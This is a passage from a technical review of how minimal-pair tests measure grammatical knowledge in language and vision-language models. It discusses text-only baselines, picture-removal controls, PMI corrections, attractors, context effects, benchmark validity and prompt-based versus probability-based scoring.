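ARO-Flickr's wrong captions are strings like "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". BLIP can reject them because they are ungrammatical, and OPT, which takes only text, scored 98.6%. Subtracting the text part removes this grammatical signal, so accuracy drops sharply. On SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are fluent sentences, subtracting the whole text part also lowered accuracy, but subtracting a tuned fraction of it raised the three scores to between 92% and 97%.

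In *EViL-Probe*, Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2024) checked for the same weakness in 55 existing datasets, which they sorted by what differs between the two captions. Their text-only baseline chose the caption in each pair with the higher pseudo-log-likelihood under BERT. It was right in 82% of pairs that swap who does what to whom, 75% of those that change a noun or a verb, and 70% of those that change a spatial relation. Nonsense captions such as "A candy cane is sucking a woman" probably explain the highest figure. Some datasets use every caption once as the right answer and once as the wrong one, so a text-only model can't score above 50% on these.

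For pairs that differ in number, such as "There are 5 players" and "There are 6 players", the baseline scored 52%. Both captions are grammatical and plausible, so a model has to use the picture to tell which is correct. Seven vision-language models, which judged each caption separately as a match or a mismatch, were right between 51% and 57% of the time. These models are several years old, but their scores show that a model can be unable to use the number of objects even when the picture shows it.

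Newer tests that ask questions about pictures also differ in how much a model can answer without the picture. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 57% to 94% of 960 questions correctly with the picture and 49% to 60% without it. GPT-6-Luna, for example, fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. The questions come with answer options, so some correct answers without the picture are lucky guesses. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models got 1% to 9% right without the picture. We need to know a model's score without the picture before we can treat a high score as evidence that it used the picture.

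### Ways to take the picture away

Researchers use several controls, and they don't all measure the same effect.

| Control | What the comparison isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second model, trained and tested with noise | The total effect of pictures in training and testing | Whether the training pictures or the test picture made the difference |
| The original model, tested with noise or a blank picture | The effect of the test picture | Whether the model is reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input |
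| A text-only model trained on the same captions | The difference between predicting with and without pictures | Whether the two models differ in other ways |
| The original model, tested with the wrong picture | Whether the picture's content matters | How much of the drop comes from misleading content rather than missing information |

Kuribayashi and Baldwin's captioning experiment used the first control for its agreement pairs. Adding the second would have separated the two effects. If a model trained with pictures still scored high when tested with noise, the pictures would have helped it learn something it could apply without them. If its score fell to that of the noise-trained control, it probably needed the picture during testing.

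To reduce overfitting, Kuribayashi and Baldwin replaced each training picture with white noise with a probability of 0.2. The models were therefore trained to predict some captions without a picture, so their probabilities under noise should be a reasonable estimate of P(s). In the BLiMP test, every sentence came with noise, which might give a model trained only on noise an unfair advantage, so Kuribayashi and Baldwin included the model trained on mismatched pictures.

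In theory, P(s) is the average of P(s | v) over all pictures, but calculating that average requires running the model many times. Lin and colleagues found that one to three noise pictures worked about as well as thousands of real ones. *VLIS* (2023), a method for generating text about pictures, uses one black and one white picture instead.

Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2024), in *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes*, trained a separate text-only model because their captioning model produced degenerate output without a picture. They started from an earlier version of the captioning model and trained it further on the captions alone. An ordinary language model may underestimate how common certain words are in captions, which would exaggerate the picture's contribution. In a minimal pair, such errors matter only if they affect the two captions differently.

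### Correcting for language bias

*MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) scores a caption by its average PMI per token, using a black picture to estimate the text-only probabilities. For two captions of equal length, the difference between their scores is the part of the margin that comes from the picture, divided by the number of tokens.

One test used 723 grey pictures of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables. The model scored pairs of captions like "This tomato is gray" and "This tomato is red". The uncorrected score was higher on average for the natural colour in a third of the kinds, but the MASS score was higher for it in only one. In a counting test where the right captions had large numbers and the wrong ones had small numbers, MASS raised accuracy from 66.8% to 76.7%. The gain was smaller, from 65.4% to 70.0%, when the numbers in the wrong captions were balanced.

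However, some of the other gains can't come from removing language bias. If a model has one caption and must choose between two pictures, P(s) is the same for both, so subtracting its logarithm can't change the choice. Yet on SVO-Probes, a benchmark that changes the subject, verb or object of a caption, MASS raised the score for choosing pictures from 21.5% to 50.1%. This is probably because Chung and colleagues' formula for the uncorrected score averages the tokens' probabilities, while MASS averages their logarithms. Since MASS both corrects for language bias and averages differently, its gains in choosing captions may also come partly from the logarithms.

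Lin and colleagues' results on Winoground are easier to interpret. Each Winoground item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a model gets credit for choosing captions only if it is right for both pictures. Let T be the text preference for the first caption, and I₁ and I₂ the contributions of the two pictures in favour of their own captions. The margins are then

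first picture: T + I₁

second picture: −T + I₂

A text preference that favors the right caption for one picture favors the wrong caption for the other by the same amount, so a model can never get credit from it alone. For LLaVA-1.5, subtracting the text preference raised the score for choosing captions from 36.3% to 44.3%. The score for choosing pictures stayed at 37.0%, because the caption is the same for both pictures and the same amount is subtracted from each.

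This correction suits tests of whether a caption is true of a picture. But in a test of agreement, it would subtract the preference the test is meant to measure, such as the model's preference for "two rectangles play" over "two rectangles plays".

### The caption that fits or the caption that is grammatical?

A caption can be ungrammatical but fit its picture, or grammatical but false. If a picture shows two red rectangles playing soccer, "two red rectangles plays soccer" describes the scene with the wrong verb form, while "a red rectangle plays soccer" is grammatical but describes a different scene. Sometimes the correct verb form does depend on the picture. "The sheep sleeps" and "the sheep sleep" are both grammatical, and the right choice depends on how many sheep there are.

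Studdiford and Misra used both kinds of choice in their experiment with invented nouns. To decide when to stop training, they checked whether the models chose the singular or plural noun to match new pictures. The agreement test that followed used sentences without pictures, so the picture's part of the margin was zero. The models could still use what they had learned from pictures about whether a noun was singular or plural, but this now affected the text part. Splitting the margin at test time therefore doesn't measure how much pictures helped during training.

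Other tests mix the two choices. In *Hit or Be Hit*, Zgreabăn, Gatt and Mosteiro (2025) swapped the participants in captions to produce pairs like "A player hits a ball" and "A ball hits a player". Their method also produced "A woman gives a book the girl", which a model could reject on grammar alone. The three models they tested were close to chance overall. The models chose the right caption much less often when an automatic measure rated both captions as equally grammatical, which suggests that they sometimes succeeded by using grammar rather than the picture. But Zgreabăn and colleagues didn't check for badly generated captions, and an automatic rating is only a rough measure of grammaticality.

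All three are contrastive models, and one of them is OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP turns the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. This gives a matching score, not the probability of a sentence, so the chain rule doesn't apply. Training rewards CLIP for giving a picture's own caption a higher score than the captions of other pictures. In theory, the best score for this task is the PMI plus a constant, so it leaves out the text part.

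CLIP's training therefore does little to make it distinguish "play" from "plays" when both captions describe the same scene. On ARO-Flickr, it chose the unshuffled caption only 60% of the time, compared with 99.5% for BLIP's caption probabilities. We shouldn't treat a difference between two CLIP scores as a margin between two log-probabilities.

### When the picture shows a different number

Grammatical number can differ from the number of visible objects, as Kuribayashi and Baldwin acknowledge. The caption "boys with eyes like that drive me crazy" appears beside a picture of one boy, but "boys" is plural because it means boys of a certain kind. A picture of one pair of scissors can be described with a plural verb ("the scissors are"), and a picture of five children with a singular one ("every child is"). Kuribayashi and Baldwin removed words like "family" from the data, but this doesn't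 remove these cases.

In such a pair, a model that uses the picture correctly can be more likely to get the grammar wrong. Suppose the text part of the margin is +0.5 in favour of "drive", but the single boy in the picture contributes −0.8. The total is −0.3, so the model gives "drives" the higher probability and fails the pair, although it would have passed without the picture. If the text part were +2.0, the total would be +1.2 and the model would pass.

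Captions also mention things the picture doesn't show, such as the cabinet in "the walls over the toilet need a small cabinet". This mismatch has little direct effect on the comparison, because "cabinet" is in both captions.

The picture may do little to make the verb more predictable. In an example from *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026), the word "sleeping" stayed hard to predict even with the picture, which didn't clearly show the action. Haley and colleagues calculated the PMI between individual words and pictures in 30 languages. On average, it decreased from nouns to adjectives to verbs to auxiliaries, such as "is" and "are". Still pictures may understate how much visual context helps predict verbs, since actions take time. The averages also cover only the words that occur in the captions, while an agreement margin depends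 on how the picture affects the probability of the wrong form too.

Kuribayashi and Baldwin's artificial pictures may make the right verb form too easy to find. The program that drew them put the second noun's shapes on top of each of the subject's shapes, then put the action's icon over the subject's shape. In the picture for "two red rectangles with a black circle", each rectangle has its own circle, so there are two circles even though the noun is singular. If each rectangle also has its own soccer icon, the number of icons gives the verb form, with one icon for "plays" and several for "play".

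A model could learn this visual rule from the ambiguous captions and get every test pair right without identifying the subject. The white-noise control can't rule this out, because its images have no icons to count. ViT-base's 57-point advantage at step 100 might mean that pictures helped it learn the hierarchical rule, or only that it could read the verb form from the test picture.

One way to find out would be to show the model an image of a single rectangle playing soccer and compare the probabilities of "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer" and the same caption with "plays". A model that follows the hierarchical rule should still assign a higher probability to "play", whereas one that counts icons should assign a higher probability to "plays".

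## What else in the test items or their context can tip the comparison?

Agreement tests built from templates usually include only a few verbs for each type of sentence. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) show that the choice of verbs can change a model's score. One of Marvin and Linzen's templates produces "The senators that the skater ___ are young", with "like", "hate" and "love" as the available verbs. BERT gave "like" a higher probability than the correct "likes", and so got two of the three verbs right. But the verbs BERT gave the highest probability in that position were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and for all four the correct form was more probable than the incorrect one.

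Hand-picked verbs can also make a score too high, if the model happens to do well on them and badly on others. Newman and colleagues therefore separate two questions. One is whether the model prefers the right form of any verb we might put in the sentence. The other is how often the verb would be right if the model wrote the sentence itself. They propose a measure for each:

equally weighted score = share of all verbs for which P(v⁺ | c) > P(v⁻ | c)

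model-weighted score = Σ P(v⁺ | c) / Σ [P(v⁺ | c) + P(v⁻ | c)]

Here c is the opening of the sentence, v⁺ and v⁻ are the right and wrong forms of a verb, and the sums cover every verb on a long list. In their toy example, the opening is "The keys to the cabinet" and the language has only two verbs. The individual probabilities below are invented, but they add up to the example's totals.

| Verb | Right form | Wrong form |
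|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.60 | is: 0.10 |
| exist | exist: 0.10 | exists: 0.20 |

This model would score 100% on a test that used only "be". Its equally weighted score is 50%, because it gets one of the two verbs right. Its model-weighted score is 70%, the chance that a verb drawn from the model has the right form. A few very probable verbs can dominate the model-weighted score. The equally weighted score avoids this, but it ignores how strongly the model prefers one form of each verb over the other.

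Newman and colleagues compiled a list of 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were both single tokens, which left between 980 and 1,265 depending on the model. These are some of the results for BERT (the version that distinguishes capital letters) and the largest GPT-2:

| Sentences | Model | Hand-picked verbs | All verbs, equally weighted | All verbs, model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
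| Simple | BERT | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Simple | GPT-2 | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Verb in a clause like "(said) the author laughs" | BERT | 89% | 67% | 92% |
| Verb in a clause like "(said) the author laughs" | GPT-2 | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | BERT | 93% | 83% | 91% |
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | GPT-2 | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | BERT | 90% | 73% | 81% |
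| BLiMP agreement pairs | GPT-2 | 91% | 75% | 82% |

The hand-picked verbs nearly always gave a higher score than the full list. (The last column is based on probabilities rather than right and wrong choices, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.) The failures were concentrated among verbs that were unlikely in the sentence. On one type of relative clause, BERT's equally weighted score was over 94% for verbs in the top 90% of its probability distribution, but under 80% for verbs in the bottom 0.001%.

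Some of GPT-2's failures on simple sentences may not be agreement errors. "The officer experience" can continue as "The officer experience is overwhelming", where "experience" is a noun. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so it can't rule out the noun reading when it predicts "experience".

The artificial captions in Kuribayashi and Baldwin's captioning experiment contain only ten actions, so a test with all ten covers every verb in that small language. The natural captions contain whichever verb a person chose for the picture, so results on them are better evidence about likely verbs than about arbitrary ones.

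Researchers still use long verb lists. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of how agreement works inside models, adds up probabilities over about 1,100 verb pairs. But there is little evidence on whether newer models still do worse on unlikely verbs. The closest evidence comes from White and Arase's rare-word version of BLiMP. On contrasts of word form such as agreement, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral were about as accurate with very rare words as with the original ones (the median change was +0.4 points). This doesn't settle the question, because a word can be common in general but unlikely in a particular sentence. Also, the verb tested in some of their agreement pairs is just "has" or "have", which is common however rare the other words are.

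### Singular subjects, plural subjects and attractors

A model can be much better with one grammatical number than with the other, and a combined score hides this. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured it with what they call the grammaticality margin, which is the probability of the right verb form divided by that of the wrong one:

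G = P(v⁺ | c) / P(v⁻ | c)

Its logarithm is the margin of a single-word comparison. They also used a combined measure, the total effect of changing the subject's number, which for one sentence and verb equals

total effect = G(singular subject) × G(plural subject) − 1

Suppose the total effect is 15, so the product of the two values of G is 16. If both values are 4, the model gets both versions of the sentence right. If G is 0.5 for the singular subject and 32 for the plural one, the model gets the singular version wrong. The total effect is the same in both cases, so we need to know the two margins separately.

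Finlayson and colleagues calculated G for GPT-2 Medium on six sentence types, with 300 sentence openings each. Average G was higher for plural subjects in every type, whether any attractor was singular or plural. They suggest that GPT-2 may treat the plural verb as a default, since English marks only the singular with "-s".

A noun between the subject and the verb lowered the margin, and lowered it more if its number differed from the subject's. The noun matters more than the distance between subject and verb. Adverbs had little effect, even though "The father openly and deliberately avoids" separates the two by as many words as "The mother behind the cars approves".

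Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*) tested eleven base models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the original GPT to Gemma 3. Their sentences included "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed", in all combinations of singular and plural. The table gives the average margins, in bits, implied by their statistical estimates. Each bit is a factor of two, so a margin of 7.2 bits means the right verb is about 150 times as probable as the wrong one.

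| Subject | Other noun has the same number | Other noun has a different number |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Plural | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Here singular subjects have the larger margin unless there is an attractor, so a larger margin for plural subjects is not a general property of language models. The verbs may explain the difference from GPT-2 Medium. Von der Malsburg and Padó used "was" and "were" in these sentences, while Finlayson and colleagues used verbs like "admire" and "avoid", whose plural form is usually more common. The same contrast appeared in the early training steps that Michaelov and Arnett studied.

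Attractors have a more consistent effect. In the table, a plural attractor reduces the preference for the correct verb by over 2 bits when the subject is singular, while a singular attractor reduces it by only about a third of a bit when the subject is plural. Human readers show a similar asymmetry. They read the wrong verb faster after a plural attractor in sentences like "The key to the cabinets were rusty", but there is little sign of such an effect when the subject is plural.

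One possible reason is that the models represent plural nouns with an active signal and singular nouns mostly by its absence. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for such signals in Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into separate features. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had a weaker effect. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave similar results. If plural nouns carry the stronger signal, a plural attractor should interfere more than a singular one.

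Attractors still affect much larger models. Jumelet and colleagues found that mismatched attractors lowered the margins of Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion) on their multilingual benchmark, while nouns that matched the subject raised them. Distance alone again did not lower the margins.

The details depend on the construction, though. Von der Malsburg and Padó also tested relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer wants to promote", where the misleading noun comes before the subject. The models' results differed, and none reproduced the whole human pattern. A single average for "sentences with attractors" would hide these differences too. For the captioning models, whose test captions all contain an attractor, separate results for singular and plural subjects would help.

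### Text before the pair

Most tests score each sentence on its own, but language models normally process long texts. If we put the same text x before both sentences of a pair, the margin becomes

log P(s⁺ | x) − log P(s⁻ | x)

Like a shared opening, x cancels but can still affect the comparison. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, measured this effect in GPT-2 and five OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They put up to about 1,000 tokens of text before pairs from BLiMP and a smaller, hand-written benchmark. The added sentences were grammatical or ungrammatical and came from the same type of contrast as the test pair or from other types, with Wikipedia sentences as a control.

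| Text before the pair | Change in BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences, same contrast | Up to 20 points higher |
| Grammatical sentences, other contrasts | Slightly higher |
| Ungrammatical sentences, same contrast | Over 70 points lower in the largest model, beyond 700 tokens |
| Ungrammatical sentences, other contrasts | Up to 20 points lower |
| Wikipedia sentences | No significant effect of length |

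The effects grew with the length of the preceding text, except when that text came from Wikipedia. Larger models lost more accuracy after ungrammatical sentences. A loss of 70 points from 80%, for example, would leave 10%. A model that could no longer distinguish the two sentences would score about 50%, by chance. A score far below that means the model still distinguishes them but, after many sentences like "The dogs barks", continues the pattern of errors.

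Sinha and colleagues checked whether simple similarity between the preceding text and the test sentence could explain the effect. Overlap in words and grammatical relations had almost no correlation with accuracy on individual pairs (below 0.05). They attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training.

The Wikipedia result suggests that ordinary tests, which score sentences in isolation, give about the same accuracy as tests that score them after unrelated text. But if a program leaves earlier grammatical test sentences in the input, later pairs become easier, and if it leaves ungrammatical ones, later pairs become harder. Each pair should therefore start from an empty or fixed context.

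A later study, *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024), shows that context also matters in more recent models, where the structure of one sentence changes the probability of the next. The effects were asymmetrical, more so in newer and larger models, and a surprising first sentence tended to have a stronger influence. The study didn't test whether ungrammatical text can reverse a preference for grammatical sentences, so it doesn't show whether newer models would also lose 70 points.

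### When speakers accept the "wrong" sentence

A model can also lose points because the test is wrong. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reanalysed human judgments of 348 BLiMP pairs and 1,693 pairs from a Quebec French benchmark. In 5.5% of the English pairs and 6.6% of the French ones, at most half of the judges chose the sentence meant to be grammatical.

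One of the French pairs begins "La majorité des amis de Pierre" ("most of Pierre's friends") and continues with either the plural verb "organisent" or the singular "organise". The benchmark counts only the plural as correct, but half of the judges chose the singular, probably because both are in use. Of the ten language models Tang and Qu tested, five chose the plural and five chose the singular. English has similar cases, such as "the family is" and "the family are", which is one reason to exclude such nouns.

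If both sentences are equally acceptable in 6% of pairs, a model with perfect grammar should score only about 97%. This hardly matters when a model scores 70%, but it can decide a comparison between models that score 96% and 98%.

The usual safeguard is to have native speakers check the pairs. For *BLiMP-RO*, 50 to 56 speakers judged each Romanian pair. For *TatBLiMP* (2026), a benchmark for Tatar, one native speaker checked every pair and discarded those whose "bad" sentence was accidentally grammatical.

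Checking the pairs with a language model would be cheaper, but Tang and Qu found two problems with this. When three recent models chose the better sentence of each BLiMP pair, they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs that the human judges didn't support, while a single human judge caught 47%. The models also flagged good pairs that are hard for language models, so a benchmark filtered this way makes models look better than they are. Among pairs that people supported, the ten tested models were 18.9 points less accurate on those that Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged than on the rest. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the tested models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random had no effect.

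### Testing whether agreement is required

Jumelet and colleagues couldn't have speakers check every pair in 101 languages, apart from spot checks. Instead, they used corpora in which annotators have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. If a language requires a verb to agree with its subject, plural subjects should almost always have plural verbs in real text. These are the shares for sentences in which the subject comes before the verb:

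| Subject | Verb | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Plural | Singular | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Singular | Singular | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Singular | Plural | 1.2% | 2.5% |

In Dutch, a singular subject requires a singular verb and a plural subject requires a plural verb. In Turkish, a plural subject can take either verb form and usually takes the singular. A pair that counted the singular verb as an error would penalize a model that had learned Turkish correctly.

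Jumelet and colleagues make this decision separately for each combination of language, feature (number, person or gender), verb type and subject-verb order. The order matters because Arabic verbs, for example, can agree in number when they follow the subject but not when they precede it. They use a binomial test to compare the rate of agreement with 90%. If the rate is significantly higher, they keep the pairs in the benchmark, and if it is significantly lower, they discard them. If neither result is significant, they label the agreement "uncertain" and keep the pairs.

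The uncertain cases often have too little data. Even if all of 21 sentences show agreement, a true rate of 90% would produce that result about 11% of the time (0.9²¹), which is above the 10% threshold for significance. Correcting for multiple tests makes the requirement even stricter. In 14 of the 101 languages, no combination passed the test, so all of their pairs are uncertain, and their results need more caution than those for Dutch.

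Passing the test also doesn't prove that agreement is obligatory. If speakers had a free choice but made the verb agree 95% of the time, the rate in a large enough corpus would be significantly above 90%. This would be a limited problem, since a model that had learned the usual form would still get most pairs right.

Discarding optional cases can unbalance the test set, even when the remaining items are valid. For Turkish number agreement, only the pairs with singular subjects remain, so a model that always chose the singular verb would get all of them right.

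### Three forms instead of two

A minimal pair gives a model only one wrong form to prefer. The Georgian study by Gallagher and Heyer gives it two wrong forms, because it compares the nominative, dative and ergative forms of the same noun ("bavshvi", "bavshvs" and "bavshvma" for "child"). They found suitable sentences by searching a grammatically annotated corpus for particular combinations of subject and object.

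The third form shows which case a model prefers when it is wrong. When the dative was correct, failing models gave the nominative the highest probability 83% of the time. They did the same in 74% of failures where the ergative was correct. When the nominative was correct, failing models chose the dative 79% of the time and rarely the ergative. This order matches the cases' frequency in the corpus, which has 11,438 nominatives, 10,034 datives and only 475 ergatives.

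With ordinary minimal pairs, which offer only one wrong form, the result would have depended on which wrong form the researchers chose. The five models that Gallagher and Heyer scored on the noun alone got the ergative right in 24% of tests on average. If the same tests had offered only the ergative and the nominative, accuracy could have been at most about 44%, because the nominative would still have been more probable than the ergative wherever it had the highest probability of all the forms. With only the ergative and the dative, accuracy could have been as high as about 81%. Both limits are rough estimates based on averages.

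## Do other ways of questioning the model give the same answer?

Often they don't. Most of the scores so far come from the probabilities of the test sentences themselves. We can also tell the model that a sentence is grammatical, or ask it a question, and this can change accuracy on the same pairs by almost 30 points. There are three main alternatives:

| Method | What the model reads | What we compare |
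|---|---|---|
| Statement first | "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", then one sentence of the pair | The probability of the whole text with each sentence |
| Yes/No | A question about whether one sentence is acceptable | The probability of "Yes" for each sentence |
| Forced choice | Both sentences, labelled A and B, and a question about which is acceptable | The model's choice, or the probabilities of "A" and "B" |

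In the first method, the statement is a shared opening, so its own probability cancels. In Yes/No scoring, each sentence s gets the score

P(Yes | s) / [P(Yes | s) + P(No | s)]

and the pair counts as correct if the grammatical sentence scores higher. The model doesn't have to reject the ungrammatical one. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the more probable answer is "Yes" for both sentences, but the pair is still correct.

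### The dispute over direct questions

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, including ChatGPT, whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were correct, and they asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "Yes" 74.7% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The models often changed their answers, but taking each model's most frequent answer to a sentence didn't help, because 85% of those answers were "Yes". People were more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and more consistent.

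Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules. The models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences for only one of the eight phenomena tested, agreement errors caused by a misleading plural noun.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) argue that such a question also tests whether the model can report the result of applying a rule. For example, we can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or we can quote those words and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that did the second task perfectly would give each word the same probability as in the first, but an actual model may not.

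Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with three kinds of prompt in six models, testing word prediction, plausibility and grammar, the last with 735 sentence pairs. Direct probabilities were always best on grammar, with only a few exceptions on the other tests. Every model that did better than chance was more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one at a time. Hu and Levy therefore argue that failing on a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks a rule. However, their single-sentence test was strict, because "No" had to be more probable than "Yes" for an ungrammatical sentence. A general preference for "Yes" lowers that score but has much less effect on the comparison described above.

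In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to the original 80 sentences. They found high accuracy with minimal pairs except on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which people also scored below 50%. They then repeated the direct question with the instruction that the human participants had seen, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The preference for "yes" disappeared in three of four models. Two older models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. The original result therefore depended partly on the age of the models and the form of the answer.

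Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models might not understand the question. They replied that a model shows a warning when it can't complete a request, and that no warnings appeared. This is weak evidence, since a model can answer fluently without having interpreted the question correctly. Their better reply is that if we dismiss every test that models fail, the claim that they have human-like language can never be refuted. But the narrower claim that a model has learned a particular rule remains testable, because the model can also fail on minimal pairs.

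### Nine methods in two languages

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine methods on BLiMP and on CLiMP, a Chinese benchmark with 16 contrasts. They tested six models in each language, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned, and wrote five versions of each prompt or statement. These are the averages over the six models:

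| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| MeanLP | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| PenLP | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Statement first, log-probability | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Statement first, MeanLP | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| Statement first, PenLP | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Statement that A is acceptable and B is not | 65.9% | 63.5% |
| Forced choice | 79.9% | 74.2% |
| Yes/No | 84.4% | 80.7% |

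Putting the statement first gave better results than plain log-probability for every model in both languages, and in Chinese it was the best method for all six. Yes/No scoring was best for five of the six models in English, but it was much less consistent. The base version of Llama 3 scored 73.6% with it, below the 79.6% it scored on bare sentences, while the instruction-tuned version scored 88.9%.

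It is unclear why the statement helps. In the theory of messages and errors, the margin grows as errors become rarer, and a model may have learned that errors are rarer in text described as grammatical. But a bare sentence is also an unusual input, so any opening might help. Repeating the test with an opening that doesn't mention grammar would distinguish between the two explanations.

Forced choice did worse partly because models chose one letter too often. Mixtral, for example, chose A in 70% of the English pairs, although A was right only about half the time. Ide and colleagues presented each pair in only one order, chosen at random. Their result may underestimate forced choice, because asking in both orders and adding up the log-probabilities of the right answers removes a constant bias toward one letter.

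Yes/No scoring was also the least affected by token length. The correlation between getting a pair right and the number of extra tokens in the grammatical sentence was −0.02 in English and 0.05 in Chinese. With the statement first, it was −0.12 and −0.14 for the plain log-probability, and 0.09 and 0.18 for PenLP. This is probably because Yes/No scoring puts the sentence in the input and scores only a one-word answer, so a longer sentence doesn't add more log-probabilities to the total.

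The two best methods had different strengths. For most models, Yes/No scoring was better on subject-verb agreement, and the statement was better on quantifiers such as "fewer than six". Ide and colleagues therefore combined them by majority vote, using three predictions from one method and two from the other. The better of the two mixtures beat the best single prompt or statement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. But the better mixture varied by model, so a researcher would need other labelled pairs to choose between them.

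The base version of Qwen2 had the highest English score, 90.2%, which is higher than the accuracy of individual people on BLiMP but lower than that of their majority vote. Neither method removed the effect of attractors. Averaged over both methods and all models, agreement accuracy fell from 94.5% without an attractor to 90.4% with one in a relative clause.

### What later training does to the scores

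White and Arase used the same three kinds of score on their frequency-controlled version of BLiMP. The table gives the average accuracy over its three levels of word frequency:

| Model | Bare sentences | Statement first | Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
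| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

The seven base models averaged 76.8% accuracy on bare sentences, 79.7% with the statement and 76.7% with Yes/No scoring. The statement raised accuracy for every model. Yes/No scoring raised it for five base models but failed almost completely for the small Gemma model and lowered Mistral's score by 5 points.

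The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B scored only 58.9% on bare sentences but had the highest accuracy in the study with Yes/No scoring, so the first score alone would greatly understate how much English grammar it has learned. Its base version scored 77.4% and 81.1% with the same two methods, so the model had probably learned much of the necessary information before the later training. An instruction-tuned model's low score on bare sentences may therefore reflect that training rather than missing grammar. White and Arase suggest that, after such training, the probability of a bare sentence depends partly on the style and dialogue format that the model has learned to produce.

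On sentences with very rare words, Gemma's average margin was almost the same in the base model (2.62) and the tuned one (2.58), but accuracy fell from 76.0% to 58.3%. If the margins follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must be about 3.7 in the base model and 12 in the tuned one. This rough estimate suggests that later training mainly made the margins more variable, rather than shifting them all towards the ungrammatical sentences.

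A drop this large is unusual. White and Arase write that instruction tuning consistently lowers accuracy on bare sentences, but their figures for Llama 3.1 70B show a rise of about a point. In the multilingual benchmark by Jumelet and colleagues, later training lowered accuracy by an estimated 3.3 points across 42 models, after accounting for model size and family. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.8% for the largest Gemma 3 and from 90.2% to 89.3% for the largest Llama 3. Scoring the sentences in the chat format the Gemma 3 models were trained on didn't improve their accuracy.

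The simplest precaution is to score the base version if the developer has released it. If only the tuned version is available, a researcher can report the bare-sentence score alongside the scores from the statement and the Yes/No question. None of this helps with Kuribayashi and Baldwin's captioning models, which learned only to write captions and can't be expected to answer questions about grammar.

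The scoring method can also change the conclusion about a particular contrast. On pairs that test whether a verb can drop its object, accuracy on bare sentences barely changed between common and very rare words (66.6% and 65.0%), but with Yes/No scoring it fell from 87.0% to 72.6%. On one type of agreement pair, the bare-sentence score fell from 91.1% to 87.4%, while the Yes/No score stayed around 96%. With common words, the statement also cut the median loss of accuracy caused by attractors from 24.3 points to 10.3.

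### Do the answers and the probabilities measure the same thing?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared direct probabilities with prompts in 21 open models. Direct probabilities did better in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompts did better in larger ones. This fits the argument that answering a question places an extra demand on a model, which stronger models can meet.

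But the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25. For example, if each method were right on 85% of the pairs, this kappa would mean they agreed on about 81%, compared with 75% if their errors were unrelated.

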